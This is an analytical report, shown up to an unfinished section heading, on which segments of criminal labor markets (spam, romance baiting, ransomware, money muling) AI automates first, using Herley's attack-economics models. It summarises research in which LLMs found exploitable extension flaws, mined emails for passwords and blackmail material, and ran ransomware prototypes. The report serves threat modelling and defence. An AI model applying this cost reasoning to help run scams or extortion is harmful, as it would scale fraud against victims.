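# Which segments of criminal labor markets AI automates first, and why

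## What is a criminal labor market, and what would count as automating part of it?

A criminal labor market consists of the hiring, contracting and coercion that offenders use to get other people to do the work of crime. Online, much of it looks like ordinary employment. Groups advertise vacancies, interview candidates and pay salaries or commissions, and people who need money post résumés. Kaspersky's *Dark web attracts laid-off workers, teenagers, and elite talent* (2025), a security company's analysis of 2,225 job posts on dark-web forums, ranks software developers as the most wanted technical recruits, at 17% of vacancies. Penetration testers, who probe networks for weaknesses, come next at 12%, and money launderers at 11%. About 69% of the job seekers named no preferred field. In other parts of the market, offenders use guards and debts instead of contracts to force people to work.

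The market divides into segments, such as bulk spam and ransomware, each with its own kind of victim, work and pay. In ransomware, intruders lock an organization's files and demand payment to release them. This report covers crime done mainly through computers. It excludes physical crime such as burglary or smuggling, except for the violence that some online scams depend on.

### The work, stage by stage

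Almost every online crime for money requires similar work. Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* reduces it to deciding whom to attack, getting access to something, and turning that access into money. *Plug and Prey?* (van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018) identified four recurring components across eight criminal business models, including ransomware, tech-support scams and the resale of stolen card details. The components are developing the tools, distributing them, taking over the victim's machine or account, and cashing out. A slightly finer division is more useful for studying the labor rather than the software: finding targets, making first contact, persuading the victim or breaking in, extracting the money, cashing out, and administering the whole operation.

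Romance baiting shows the sequence well. The scammer builds an emotional bond with the victim over weeks, then steers them into a fake investment. Much of it is run from scam compounds, guarded sites where workers, many of them trafficked, carry out online scams under quotas. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders and five victims for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. In their account, workers search for targets and make first contact in one step. A worker sends "wrong number" texts or messages from a fake dating profile and asks about the person's age, job, city and investment experience, and the team decides from the answers whether to go on. Persuasion then takes weeks or months of daily chat. A senior colleague takes over for the extraction, brings the victim to a sham trading website, lets them withdraw a small "profit" and presses for larger deposits.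 One trafficked worker had heard from a team leader that copies of such websites sell for a little over $200.

The middle of the ransomware chain is technical. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) studies the leaked internal chats of Conti, one of the largest ransomware groups of its time. In such operations, access brokers get into company networks, for instance with stolen credentials, and sell the access. Affiliates, who license the ransomware for a fee or a share of the ransom, then spread through the network, copy data out, lock the files and usually negotiate with the victim.

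Cash-out means turning stolen access, data or transfers into money the offender can keep. This is hard because banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them. A thief with a stolen banking password therefore needs a money mule, a person who receives the stolen funds in their own account and sends them on in a form the bank cannot recall. Herley argues that the supply of mules, not passwords, limits the password-stealing business, because each mule can be used only once or twice before transactions start to bounce.

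Administration may be the most underrated stage. Someone has to rent servers, test malware against antivirus products, recruit, run the payroll and answer customers. Gray and colleagues ranked Conti's members by how many others they exchanged messages with, and the top five were all managers.

### From craft to rented services

Online crime did not always have this division of labor. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how, in the 1980s and early 1990s, a small number of fairly skilled offenders built their own tools and sometimes had surprising success breaking into corporate and government networks. As the web grew, their communities grew too and came to resemble a craft with apprentices. Beginners, known as "script kiddies" or "skids", ran tools made by more experienced members, often without understanding them.

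The tools were hard to use, and sellers ended up helping buyers configure and operate them. Eventually it paid better to rent out the working tool with support included. The sale or rental of ready-made tools, access and support to other offenders is called cybercrime-as-a-service. Accidents also encouraged the shift to services. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, recounts that after the source code of Zeus, a well-known piece of crimeware, leaked, selling copies became unprofitable and "Zeus-as-a-service" took their place.

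An early spammer had to acquire mailing lists, send the mail, build the shop, stock the goods, take payments and deal with customers. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, by Thomas, Huang and colleagues, describes a later spammer who advertises replica handbags on Twitter. The spammer buys fake accounts in bulk. The account seller pays for disguised internet connections, for people who solve the puzzles meant to keep out bots, and for farms of foreign SIM cards that pass the phone check. Separate suppliers provide the web address and the hosting. An affiliate program takes the order, charges the card, arranges delivery from the factory and pays the spammer a cut. A dozen parties may share in one sale, and the spammer only needs to understand advertising.

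Renting out cybercrime tools changed the work as much as the business. Collier and colleagues interviewed people who run "booter" services, which knock websites offline for a fee. They found that the work involves system administration much like the legitimate kind, and that it is tedious enough that operators burn out and quit. *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a post on their research group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, describes how services have lowered the skill barrier to near zero.

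That is true of some crimes, but not in general. Van Wegberg and colleagues examined 44,000 listings on eight anonymous marketplaces between 2011 and 2017 and found something for sale for most stages of a crime, but often in modest volume and with few options. Cash-out services had the most listings and the largest revenue. Sales from one criminal business to another totaled at least $8 million, which is small, though the true trade was larger because affiliate programs and subscriptions mostly sell through other channels. They explain the pattern with the economics of outsourcing. Interchangeable goods sell well between strangers, but custom malware requires trust, so groups tend to make it themselves or order it from people they know. The standardized tasks that look easiest for AI to automate are therefore often the ones an offender can already rent cheaply.

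### Who does the work, and for what pay

Forum novices typically spend money before they make any. *Inside LockBit* (2025) documents a $777 low-tier affiliate program that the ransomware group LockBit used to scout for recruits. Novices' later earnings are much harder to establish, and Collier and colleagues suspect that the profits people expect are often an illusion. Small specialist suppliers can do reasonably well with a mediocre service. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026) cites one such service, which disguised Android malware and took in an estimated $5,100 to $61,160 in six months. The wide range suggests how uncertain estimates of these incomes are.

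Developers and other technical staff are paid something like a salary. Kaspersky's averages, taken from job posts, are $2,000 a month for developers, $4,000 for penetration testers and over $5,000 for reverse engineers, who take software apart to see how it works. A Conti manager's budget, which Gray and colleagues found in the leaked chats, shows lower pay. It lists $97,447 a month for a main team of 52, or about $1,870 each, and $23,347 for 16 people in reverse engineering, or under $1,500 each. The two sources are some years apart and may not count the same jobs, but a payroll is better evidence of pay than a job post. Some of Conti's hires came through ordinary job sites and did not know what their employer did. Affiliates received a share of the ransom instead of a salary. In the split payments that the researchers traced, the group most often kept 20% and the affiliate took the rest.

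A coerced scam worker may need no relevant experience. Gressel and colleagues describe weeks of training, scripts to copy and paste, and quotas backed by threats of violence. Compounds also keep workers in debt by charging inflated prices for amenities. One insider recalled a bill for "breathing seaside air". The monthly wage, where there is one, is therefore a poor guide to what such a job involves.

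Money mules need even less training. Jeffreson, Pickles and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who had moved criminal money without realizing it for *Lived experiences of money muling*, a UK Home Office study. One had accepted a fake translation job at £10 an hour plus a 3% commission on the payments she forwarded. Another received £500 for passing on £2,000. A third person moved £300,000 as a favor and declined payment. In the accompanying survey, which does not represent mules in general, about a third of the reported activities happened only once.

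Skill is a poor guide to which jobs software can take over. A mule's task is trivial, but the mule contributes a bank account in a real person's name, which software can't supply by generating fluent text. A reverse engineer has rare skills but works entirely on a screen.

### Money per victim and labor per victim

The money an offender gets from a victim and the work the offender puts into that victim vary separately, and neither follows from how many people the offender contacted at the start. Accounts of online crime often combine the two in a single scale, from low-effort crime against many people to high-effort operations against chosen victims. Collier and colleagues summarize the usual picture as one in which forum communities commit large numbers of low-harm crimes and a small specialized team occasionally carries out a very harmful attack.

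| Segment | Money per victim | Labor per victim | Where the labor goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk spam | Low | Very low | Setup and upkeep, shared across all recipients |
| "Stranded friend" pleas from hijacked accounts | Low to medium | Medium to high | Live conversation with the account owner's contacts |
| Tech-support scams | Low to medium | Medium | A call or chat with each victim |
| Business email compromise | High | Medium | Study of one company, then a short exchange |
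| Romance baiting | High | Very high | Weeks or months of daily chat |
| Ransomware against organizations | High | High | Intrusion, spread through the network, negotiation |

Business email compromise is fraud in which someone impersonates an executive, colleague or supplier to redirect a company's payment. The placements are rough judgments based on the nature of the work, not on records of hours worked, and "labor" here means only the effort spent on people who end up paying.

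Romance baiting doesn't fit on a single scale from high-volume to targeted fraud. It finds victims through mass messaging, like spam, but then takes more conversation per victim than almost any other fraud, and losses frequently reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Advance-fee fraud, the old "Nigerian prince" letter, is similar. Herley points out that it begins as a scalable attack, one whose total cost rises much more slowly than the number of people attacked, and turns into manual persuasion as soon as someone replies.

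In the stranded-friend scam, an offender takes over a social media account and tells the owner's friends that the owner is stuck abroad without money. Herley cites the scam as a sign that such accounts are worth little, because the best available way to profit from one is a labor-intensive con.

Spam already takes almost no labor per victim, so AI can help there mainly by getting more recipients to respond. Romance baiting takes far more labor per victim, so AI could save a great deal of it. But the large payment expected from each victim also means that scammers can afford human labor and lose more money when they make a mistake, which is why compounds reserve the final extraction for senior staff.

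### Augmentation, replacement, uplift, and what "first" means

Most of the AI discussed here is the large language model (LLM), a system such as ChatGPT that produces text or code in response to instructions. An agent is a system in which an LLM takes a series of actions with little human input. Augmentation means that AI helps a worker do more, and replacement means that AI does the task without the worker. A scammer who pastes a victim's message into ChatGPT and sends back an edited reply is being augmented, while an agent that holds the conversation alone has replaced the scammer in that task. Neither term specifies the effect on jobs. For example, if augmentation lets each scammer handle twice as many chats, a syndicate might halve its staff or pursue twice as many victims.

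Uplift is the extra success, speed or scale that an offender gets from AI compared with the tools already available. For example, a novice who gets a working password stealer from a chatbot has almost no uplift if an equally good one was already free on a forum.

"Automated first" can mean at least four things: a segment is the first to adopt AI, the first to have tasks replaced, the first to profit, or the first to do more harm.

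Adoption of AI is the easiest sign of automation to observe and probably the least informative. Hughes and colleagues find early use of AI in large-scale, low-profit schemes that already relied on automation, such as manipulating search rankings, but little sign of wider disruption. Adoption can be universal while people still do the work. All 34 scam-compound insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI said their operations used ChatGPT daily, and none reported a scam that ran from start to finish without people.

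Replacing workers with AI does not always raise profits. Suppose a phishing crew automates its emails and collects twice as many banking passwords, but can recruit only enough money mules for 50 transfers a month. The crew no longer needs its email writer, but its income barely changes. Competition can also keep profits from rising, because a tool that every rival can buy gives none of them a lasting advantage.

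Harm can also increase when profit does not. A ransomware group that breaks into more hospitals may earn nothing extra if the hospitals refuse to pay, while patients still lose appointments and treatment. A segment that adopts AI late and becomes only modestly more efficient could also add more to total losses than one that adopted it early, because each of its victims loses so much more. For example, bulk spammers could plausibly adopt AI first, while AI adds the most harm in romance baiting.

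## Which crimes become profitable when the cost per victim falls?

Many online crimes are technically easy but rare because they would lose money. An offender can sometimes get into a bank account by guessing that the password is the name of the customer's dog. But as Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out, learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the names are worth. AI could make some of these crimes profitable by lowering the cost of targeting each victim, and the economics of cybercrime can help identify which ones.

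Most of the theory comes from Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, who was writing about scripts and spam a decade before ChatGPT.

### When an attack pays

Herley's basic condition is that the average gain from an attack must exceed its cost (E{G} − C > 0). The average covers every attempt, including failures. The cost includes finding victims and turning access into money.

Herley argues that the costs of committing cybercrime matter, though people often treat them as negligible. If an attack were free, offenders would aim it at everybody all the time, and we would have to explain why there is so little spam. A script may find dozens of victims in one day for almost nothing, but it's not obvious that it would keep finding dozens more every day.

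The most important factor is how the cost of an attack, C(N), grows with the number of targets, N. In a scalable attack, doubling the number of targets adds very little, so C(2N) is much smaller than 2C(N). Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* notes that once a spammer has the infrastructure, ten million phishing emails cost hardly more than five million. In a non-scalable attack, the cost is proportional to the number of targets. Any attack that needs research, conversation or physical presence for each victim is non-scalable, and Herley thinks most types of attack are. But scalable attacks are so visible that they alert defenders and attract competitors.

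*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) compares mass and targeted attacks using a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800. If the campaign just broke even, it cost $2,800. For the same money, an attacker who spends an hour of minimum-wage work on each target could reach 386 people, or about one for every 900,000 emails the spammer sent.

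A better success rate can't close that gap. In an experiment that Herley cites, generic phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and personalized ones fooled 72%, or 4.5 times as many. The targeted attacker therefore has to find victims who are worth much more than average, which is possible only if some people have far more to steal than others and the attacker can tell who they are.

Wealth and fame are concentrated enough that attacks requiring individual effort are worthwhile only against a small minority of people. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* puts the share of Americans with above-average wealth at under 2%, which seems low, though the argument only needs the minority to be small. Everyone else escapes these attacks, however careless they are about security, because attacking them isn't worth the attacker's time. AI could remove that protection by reducing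 the time each attack takes.

### The density rule

Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* calls a person "viable" if attacking them yields a net profit. A rich person is therefore not viable if the attacker can't get the money out.

Suppose a population of N people contains M viable ones, so that the victim density is d = M/N. Each viable person yields a net gain of G. Each of the others costs the attacker C and yields nothing. An attacker who goes after everyone gains G from dN people and loses C on the remaining (1 − d)N:

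Expected profit = N × [dG − (1 − d)C]

This is positive when dG > (1 − d)C. Moving the terms in d to one side gives d(G + C) > C, and so the rule:

**d > C / (G + C)**

If 1 person in 100 is viable, for example, a success has to bring in at least 99 times what a failure costs.

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose a viable victim is worth $2,000 and each attempt on someone who never pays costs $20, mostly in the scammer's time. The required density is then 20/2,020, or about 1 in 100. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $0.20, the required density falls to 0.20/2,000.20, or about 1 in 10,000. The table applies both costs to a million people, of whom 1 in 1,000 is viable.

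| | C = $20 | C = $0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Density needed to profit from attacking everyone | about 1 in 100 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Gain from the 1,000 viable people | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Loss on the other 999,000 | $19,980,000 | $199,800 |
| Profit or loss | −$17,980,000 | +$1,800,200 |

The scam is profitable in the second column because failed attempts cost little. It is no more convincing than in the first column, and it fools the same people.

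Attackers who can't profit from attacking everyone have to choose, and they make two kinds of mistake. They waste effort on people who never pay (false positives), and they pass over people who would have paid. Herley borrows the standard tool for such problems, a curve that plots the share of viable people attacked, tp, against the share of non-viable people attacked, fp. The most profitable point on the curve is where its slope equals

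(1 − d)/d × C/G

The attacker works down a list from the most to the least promising targets and stops when the next batch contains too few victims to cover the cost of attacking the people in it who yield nothing.

In Herley's example, an attacker shown one viable and one non-viable person at random picks out the viable one 90% of the time. If 1 person in 100 is viable and a success is worth nine times what a failure costs, the best plan is to attack only 1.6% of the population, which catches 34% of the viable people. If the cost of a failure falls elevenfold, the best plan by the same formula catches about 82% of the viable people but also attacks 18% of everyone else. The number of victims rises by a factor of 2.4, while the number of people attacked rises by a factor of more than 11. Growth in scam messages could therefore far exceed growth in the number of people who lose money.

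Cheaper attempts also help offenders with little capital. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds on average, there is a 37% chance that the first 1,000 all fail. Those failures would cost $20,000 at $20 per attempt, enough to ruin a small operator, but only $200 at $0.20 per attempt.

The rule treats G and d as fixed, but both can change. Herley notes that when many attackers steal passwords but money mules are scarce, the extra passwords reduce the value of each one. A TV Worldwide summary of one of his talks adds that independent attackers compete for the same victims. Density, d, can rise if AI makes the approach more persuasive, or fall as people learn to recognize it. The rule is therefore more useful for identifying crimes that could become profitable than for predicting how long they will stay profitable.

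This argument also applies only to people who want money and have little fear of arrest. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) contrasts a profit-maximizer, who spreads attacks over soft targets, with a state preparing to cause disruption, which hardly cares what an attack costs. A fall in cost would change the state's plans much less.

### How much of the cost AI can remove

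The worked example assumed that AI removes 99% of the cost of an attempt, which is a strong assumption. Suppose that $5 of the $20 pays for something an LLM can't supply, such as phone-verified accounts, which scammers have to keep replacing because platforms shut them down. Even if conversation became free, each attempt would still cost $5, and the required density would fall only to about 1 in 400. In general, if AI can eliminate a share s of the cost, the cost can fall by at most a factor of 1/(1 − s), which is 4 in this case.

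AI can do little to lower the cost of sending bulk spam, which was already only $0.000008 per email in Herley's example. It could still raise the response rate. But if personalization multiplied that campaign's revenue by 4.5, the extra income would be less than $0.00003 per email, so personalization could cost no more than that. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) estimates that having the cheapest commercial LLMs read half a million emails would cost roughly $60 to $100. That is $0.00012 to $0.0002 per email, several times that limit. Reading an email is not the same task as writing one, and a tenfold fall in prices would close the gap, but LLM prices still matter to a spammer with margins this thin.

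In scams based on conversation, such as advance-fee fraud, nearly all of the cost is the labor of writing back to people who reply. Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, argue that an LLM lets one scammer run hundreds or thousands of these cons in parallel, at all hours and in every language.

An LLM can't remove some of romance baiting's expenses, such as moving the money. But most of these arise only once a victim is ready to pay, and most people who never pay drop out before then. In the density rule, C is the cost of a failure, so cash-out expenses mainly reduce G. A failed romance scam takes little besides chat time, and chat is what LLMs produce most cheaply. The exception is when a victim deposits money and the bank claws it back, because that failure costs as much as a success.

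Intrusion falls somewhere in between. Ransomware groups spend heavily on labor, as Conti's payroll shows, but an affiliate may also have to buy access and rent servers before knowing whether a company will pay, so it bears those costs on failed attempts too. A clumsy attempt can also alert the defenders, which makes the next one less likely to succeed.

### Why the Nigerian prince comes from Nigeria

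Herley's model explains why scam emails often mention Nigeria even though the country is so strongly associated with fraud. On a website that catalogs scam emails, 51% of the messages named Nigeria as the source of the promised funds, and another 34% named some other West African country. Scammers make up their stories, so they could just as easily name a country without that reputation, such as Switzerland.

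Herley argues that the implausibility is useful because it puts off people who would reply but never pay, before the scammer spends any effort on them. The scammer puts effort into almost everyone who replies, so the first email serves to select whom to pursue. A more believable email would attract more people who would eventually pay, but it would also attract many more who would get suspicious after two weeks of correspondence and leave. With viable victims at perhaps 1 in 10,000 or fewer, the effort spent on those who leave would wipe out the profit.

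That reason weakens if an LLM handles the correspondence. When two weeks of emails cost a few cents, a scammer can afford to reply to doubtful people too and see who keeps responding. Schneier argues in the same essay, in a passage excerpted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2023), that far more people will fall for a subtle and flexible scammer than will believe in a king of Nigeria with a billion dollars to give away.

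Dark Reading, a security news site, draws nearly the opposite lesson from Herley. If errors and red flags usefully filter the replies, better prose from an AI may not help the scammer at all. This is right as long as a person answers the replies, because a scammer who uses ChatGPT only to polish the opening letter gets more replies but no more time to answer them. The two views therefore differ on how much of the follow-up AI can do. If an LLM chats and a person closes the deal, the scammer still needs a filter, but it can come just before the person takes over, so the opening message can be quite ordinary.

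Defenders can exploit the same weakness by creating false positives on purpose. Herley calculates the effect on an attacker who is 90% accurate and gains 20 times as much from a success as he loses on a failure. If decoys cut the density of viable targets from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the number of victims falls about 45-fold. A cut from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million reduces it 3,500-fold. *Automatic Scam-Baiting Using ChatGPT* describes a 2023 experiment in producing decoys by machine. Two ChatGPT-based systems wrote to scammers for a month and engaged over 250 real email fraudsters, getting more replies and longer conversations than the control system did.

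Wasting a scammer's time hurts the scammer only if that time is expensive. When viable targets are rare, the slope in Herley's formula is close to C/(dG), where C is the cost of an attempt, d is the density of viable targets, and G is the gain from a success. If decoys make viable targets ten times rarer, a tenfold fall in the cost of an attempt therefore cancels the effect. If bots ran both the scams and the decoys, their conversations would use only a little computing on each side.

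### Better selection of targets

AI can also help an attacker choose targets, which may be worth more than cheap labor when viable people are rare. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 is viable and a successful scam brings in ten times what a failure costs. On Herley's curves, an attacker with 90% accuracy can profitably go after only 0.19% of the viable people. With 99% accuracy, the share rises to 32%, about 170 times as many victims. If accuracy stays at 90% and the cost of a failure falls tenfold instead, the share rises only to about 5%.

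Accuracy like that is very hard to get. Herley shows that if 1 person in 10,000 is viable and an attacker needs one success in 20 attempts, the attacker has to find traits about 500 times as common among viable people as among the rest. The equivalent ratio for screening mammograms is about 14.5, after decades of work and millions of examples. An accurate selector also needs training data, possibly hundreds of known victims, and the attacker has to find those victims without a selector, which is hard when they are rare.

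An LLM may get around part of this problem because its general knowledge about people lets it interpret a profile or a conversation without training on past victims. Scam-compound workers already select targets by asking questions in their first chats, and an LLM could ask many more people the same questions. Large operations also have old chat logs to learn from, which newcomers lack. But an LLM that can infer that someone is lonely and has savings may still be unable to predict whether they will send the money. Carlini and colleagues tested how well LLMs find sensitive facts in people's files, but not how well they predict who will pay.

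### The case for skilled work

The argument so far implies that AI will first automate crimes that need many hours of ordinary labor. The economics of automation suggests instead that employers automate expensive work first.

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), which models AI's effect on public finances, gives a simple formula for the share of cost that an employer saves by replacing a worker in a task:

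Saving = 1 − R / (A × W)

Here R is the price of the capital, A is its productivity in the task and W is the wage, so R/A is the cost of one unit of work done by machine. The saving from using the machine rises with the wage.

If an AI system cost $500 a month and did one person's job, replacing a criminal developer paid $2,000 a month, the average in Kaspersky's job posts, would save 75%, and replacing a reverse engineer paid $5,000 would save 90%. Replacing a chat worker who costs the employer $400 would lose money. By this reasoning, ransomware groups have more to gain from AI than scam compounds, where coercion keeps labor cheap.

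A group that needs custom malware may be unable to find an author it trusts at any price. In that case, it gains more from an AI that writes malware than the salary figures suggest. A spammer gains little from AI if they can already rent everything they need.

The model in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2024) predicts that automation targets jobs that pay a "rent", meaning more than the worker could get elsewhere, because the employer saves the whole wage, rent included. A rent can come from workers' bargaining power or from an employer paying extra to keep staff honest, but the paper's definition excludes extra pay for rare skills or danger. Using US data for 1980 to 2016, the paper estimates that automation pushed workers out of jobs that paid about 35% more than their alternatives.

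Nobody seems to have measured rents in criminal work, but senior jobs in ransomware groups are a likely place to find them. A group has to trust its senior staff not to steal the takings or talk to the police, and it probably pays them extra for that. If so, those jobs are attractive to automate. The employer saves the money whether the extra pay is a rent or a reward for risk, though the distinction matters for judging how efficient the automation is.

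The weak point of the wage argument, when applied to crime, is its assumption that the machine costs the same for every job. A day of romance chat is a few pages of text, which even a small model can write. A day of reverse engineering may require the best model available, many failed attempts and an expert to check the results. The formula also gives the saving as a percentage of the wage, while the density rule depends on the dollars spent per attempt, which is the hourly wage multiplied by the hours worked. A hundred hours of chat at $2 an hour costs the same as four hours of hacking at $50 an hour. Romance baiting can therefore be expensive per victim even at low wages, if each victim takes weeks.

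Wages mostly help identify the workers an existing operation would most like to replace, while the density rule helps identify the people it could not profitably attack before but now can.

### Victims in the middle

Those people are probably not at either extreme of wealth. Targeted attackers already go after the richest targets, and mass attacks already reach everyone. In between are people and small organizations with more to lose than a mass attack can extract, but too little to justify a skilled person's time. Carlini and colleagues make the fullest case that AI exposes this group. They describe attackers as having had to choose between breadth, which means hitting millions of people in the same way, and depth, which means studying one valuable target. LLMs, they argue, allow both. They start from this equation, in which an exploit is a working method of taking advantage of a software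 flaw:

Value = (profit per exploit × number of people affected) − cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit

An exploit for an application with 10,000 users costs less to develop than one for an application with 10 million, but not 1,000 times less, so attackers have ignored obscure software even though it is poorly defended.

To see whether AI changes this, the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the source code of 200 Chrome browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model flagged 54 as vulnerable. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, including three serious flaws. The run cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw, not counting the checking. The researchers concluded that this was still too expensive to be profitable. Companies with millions of users offered an average reward of about $500 for flaws of the same general type, and a flaw in an extension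 with a few hundred users is worth far less.

Most of their other experiments are about what to do with a machine after breaking into it. Ordinary ransomware treats every victim alike, because writing a different attack for each one would take too long. An LLM can read the files and look for whatever each victim would pay most to protect. In half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company, a conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of its hits were correct. An LLM found over 600, with more than 95% correct. The conventional scan cost $1.50 and the LLM scan cost $60 to $100, so the LLM was the better choice only if a password was worth more than about $0.40.

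Blackmail required a better model. Given each employee's emails, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly identified one who was having an affair with a coworker. Processing the whole collection this way would have cost several thousand dollars. At $3,000, or $20 per employee, a blackmailer who found nothing else would have needed to get $3,000 from that one employee to break even. If processing cost a hundredth as much, the blackmailer would need only $30.

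The results varied a lot with the material. A search of a million web images, at about a cent each, found 12 with real financial information, or over $800 for each of the 12. A search of 680 recorded Enron phone calls and meetings cost up to $15 and found three conversations that incriminated the company.

Carlini and colleagues say their attacks were probably too expensive to be profitable in May 2025. They base their forecast on falling prices, citing estimates that the cost of a given level of LLM performance had fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 over three years. A ninefold fall would bring the cost of the extension search down to $10 per serious flaw, and a 900-fold fall would bring it to 10 cents. It is hard to dispute that costs are falling, so any list of attacks that are still too expensive to carry out with AI goes out of date quickly.

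Other parts of the argument are less secure. The researchers argue that unreliable LLMs are good enough for crime, because if 10% of attempts fail, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. That is true when a failure does little harm to the attacker and nobody notices it. But in their own example of malware that writes to a victim's contacts, one suspicious friend can warn the victim, and the attacker then loses access. Taking money from an account is also harder than getting into it. In one experiment, an LLM navigated a bank's website to wire $500 to a new recipient, for about $3 in computing, but the real bank would have asked the customer for a second confirmation.

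Others expect the same shift toward smaller victims. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) presents a prototype in which an LLM runs a ransomware attack for about $0.70, and argues that this makes it worthwhile to attack victims who were once too small. The $0.70 covers only the model, not bought access, failed negotiations or laundering the ransom. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) predicts more damaging attacks on "trailing-edge" organizations, those that lag behind in security, because more people will be able to launch more attacks for less money.

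The amount of money in the middle depends on how unequal the targets are in value. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of targets worth at least v dollars is proportional to v to the power of −1.5, a typical long-tailed pattern. If the minimum value worth attacking falls to a tenth of its former level, the number of worthwhile targets rises about 32-fold, but their combined value rises only about threefold. Cheap tailored attacks could then increase the number of victims by a much larger factor than total losses.

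Cheaper expertise could also lead attackers to pursue larger victims. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates "volume uplift", an increase in the number of attacks, from "target uplift", a shift from small victims to larger and better-defended ones. Its models generally predict more attacks, but fewer in one espionage scenario. Carlini and colleagues thought target uplift unlikely against the top targets, because the LLMs of early 2025 were worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. As LLMs catch up with the experts, that reason disappears and the wage argument becomes stronger. A group that could never hire a first-rate hacker would have less reason to settle for small companies.

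## What do cybercrime forums show about who gains from AI?

A crime can be profitable in theory for years before anyone makes a living from it, because offenders first have to hear of the method, learn it, find suppliers and get the money out. Cybercrime forums, where offenders trade advice, sell tools and complain about their earnings, offer a large open record of this process.

### How a criminal business grows

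Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Silicon den*, treat online offenders as entrepreneurs and set out six factors that decide how far a criminal business gets. Phishing for bank passwords can illustrate them:

1. Preconditions are the infrastructure that makes the crime possible, in this case online banking.
2. Barriers to entry are the skills and resources a newcomer needs, such as a convincing copy of a bank's website.
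3. Pathways to scale are ways to grow beyond a first experiment. Bulk email lets one crew reach millions of customers.
4. Bottlenecks hold that growth back. A crew may run short of money mules.
5. Weak defenders leave room to grow, for instance when banks and police respond slowly.
6. Saturation sets the final limit, as rival crews approach the same customers and the customers become wary.

An LLM helps criminals most with getting started and scaling up, because it can write web pages and emails. It helps much less with a shortage of money mules, and it can saturate the market sooner because rivals get the same help. The same AI tools can therefore help one type of crime much more than another, depending on what was limiting each.

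Criminal businesses also lack investors. A summary on Light Blue Touchpaper compares them to "a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". A malware gang can't raise venture capital or sell shares, so it must fund experiments from its profits. Hughes and colleagues add that arrests, predatory rivals and better jobs in the legitimate tech industry all reduce the number of people who might innovate. They expect offenders to copy mature technology from elsewhere, slowly and piecemeal, and to keep using an old script if it costs less than a new AI tool.

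Many newcomers to the forums want company and a place in a community as much as they want knowledge, and a chatbot that teaches hacking gives them only the knowledge. Members earn status by showing technical skill. A tool that lets a beginner produce expert-looking code threatens that order, so members argue about whether using it is "skiddy", the behavior of a script kiddie. Some defend AI by saying that only a skilled person can use it well, which keeps skill as the basis of status. People who come to a forum only to make money have less reason to care about status.

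### Why cash-out can cap income

Even if attacks were free, thieves would earn nothing extra without a way to cash out the stolen money. Florêncio and Herley's *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010) works through a $100 theft under US banking rules. The thief moves $100 from the victim's account to a mule, who keeps $10 and wires $90 abroad. When the victim reports the theft, the bank refunds the victim and takes the $100 back from the mule. The victim and the bank end up even, so the thief's $90 gain comes entirely from the mule.

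Many mules have little money, and if a mule can't repay, the bank is left with the debt. Banks therefore have reason to look for customers who receive money and promptly wire it on, which limits how much each mule can move before someone notices. A thief who sends a mule too much at once also risks the mule keeping it. These limits make mules, rather than passwords, the scarce resource.

Florêncio and Herley support the argument with the pattern of phishing attacks in 2007. The four largest US financial firms by assets together drew less than 1% of attacks, while 40% of phishing sites imitated PayPal. The large firms held far more money, but money was easier to get out of PayPal because it was built for payments between strangers. Stolen account details also sold for around 5% of the balance or less, and they would have sold for more if emptying an account were easy. The price is weaker evidence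 than the targeting because sellers often cheated buyers, which also lowers prices.

Stolen cards were also plentiful. In *Swiped*, Aliapoulios, Ballard and colleagues analyzed four years of leaked records from a shop that listed over 19 million card numbers and took in close to $104 million, or about $5.50 per card listed, sold or not.

Florêncio and Herley conclude that a small fall in the number of stolen passwords would not reduce fraud, because thieves already have more than they can use. By the same logic, an AI system that steals more passwords would not increase fraud. This reasoning applies to payments that a bank can reverse. No bank can reverse a cryptocurrency payment that a romance-baiting victim sends willingly, so money mules matter less in those scams, although the scammer still has to launder the proceeds.

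The supply of accounts may also have grown since 2010. Netcraft's *Mule-as-a-Service Infrastructure Exposed*, a security company's analysis, suggests that some networks now supply mule accounts at banks of every size as a service, though it says definitive evidence has been limited. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), also from a security company, reproduces an advertisement for deepfakes meant to pass the identity checks for opening an account. If such services work reliably, AI could ease the bottleneck by supplying accounts without recruiting people. One sign would be a rise in the price of stolen passwords relative to the balances of the accounts they unlock, because thieves could use more of the passwords.

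AI also doesn't remove the work and expense of maintaining the accounts that scammers chat from. Hughes and colleagues describe bot operators who do a lot of manual work and introduce automated posts slowly to avoid bans. In 2026, they saw a marked increase in talk of phone farms, which are banks of real handsets that make automated accounts look like ordinary users.

### A hundred million posts

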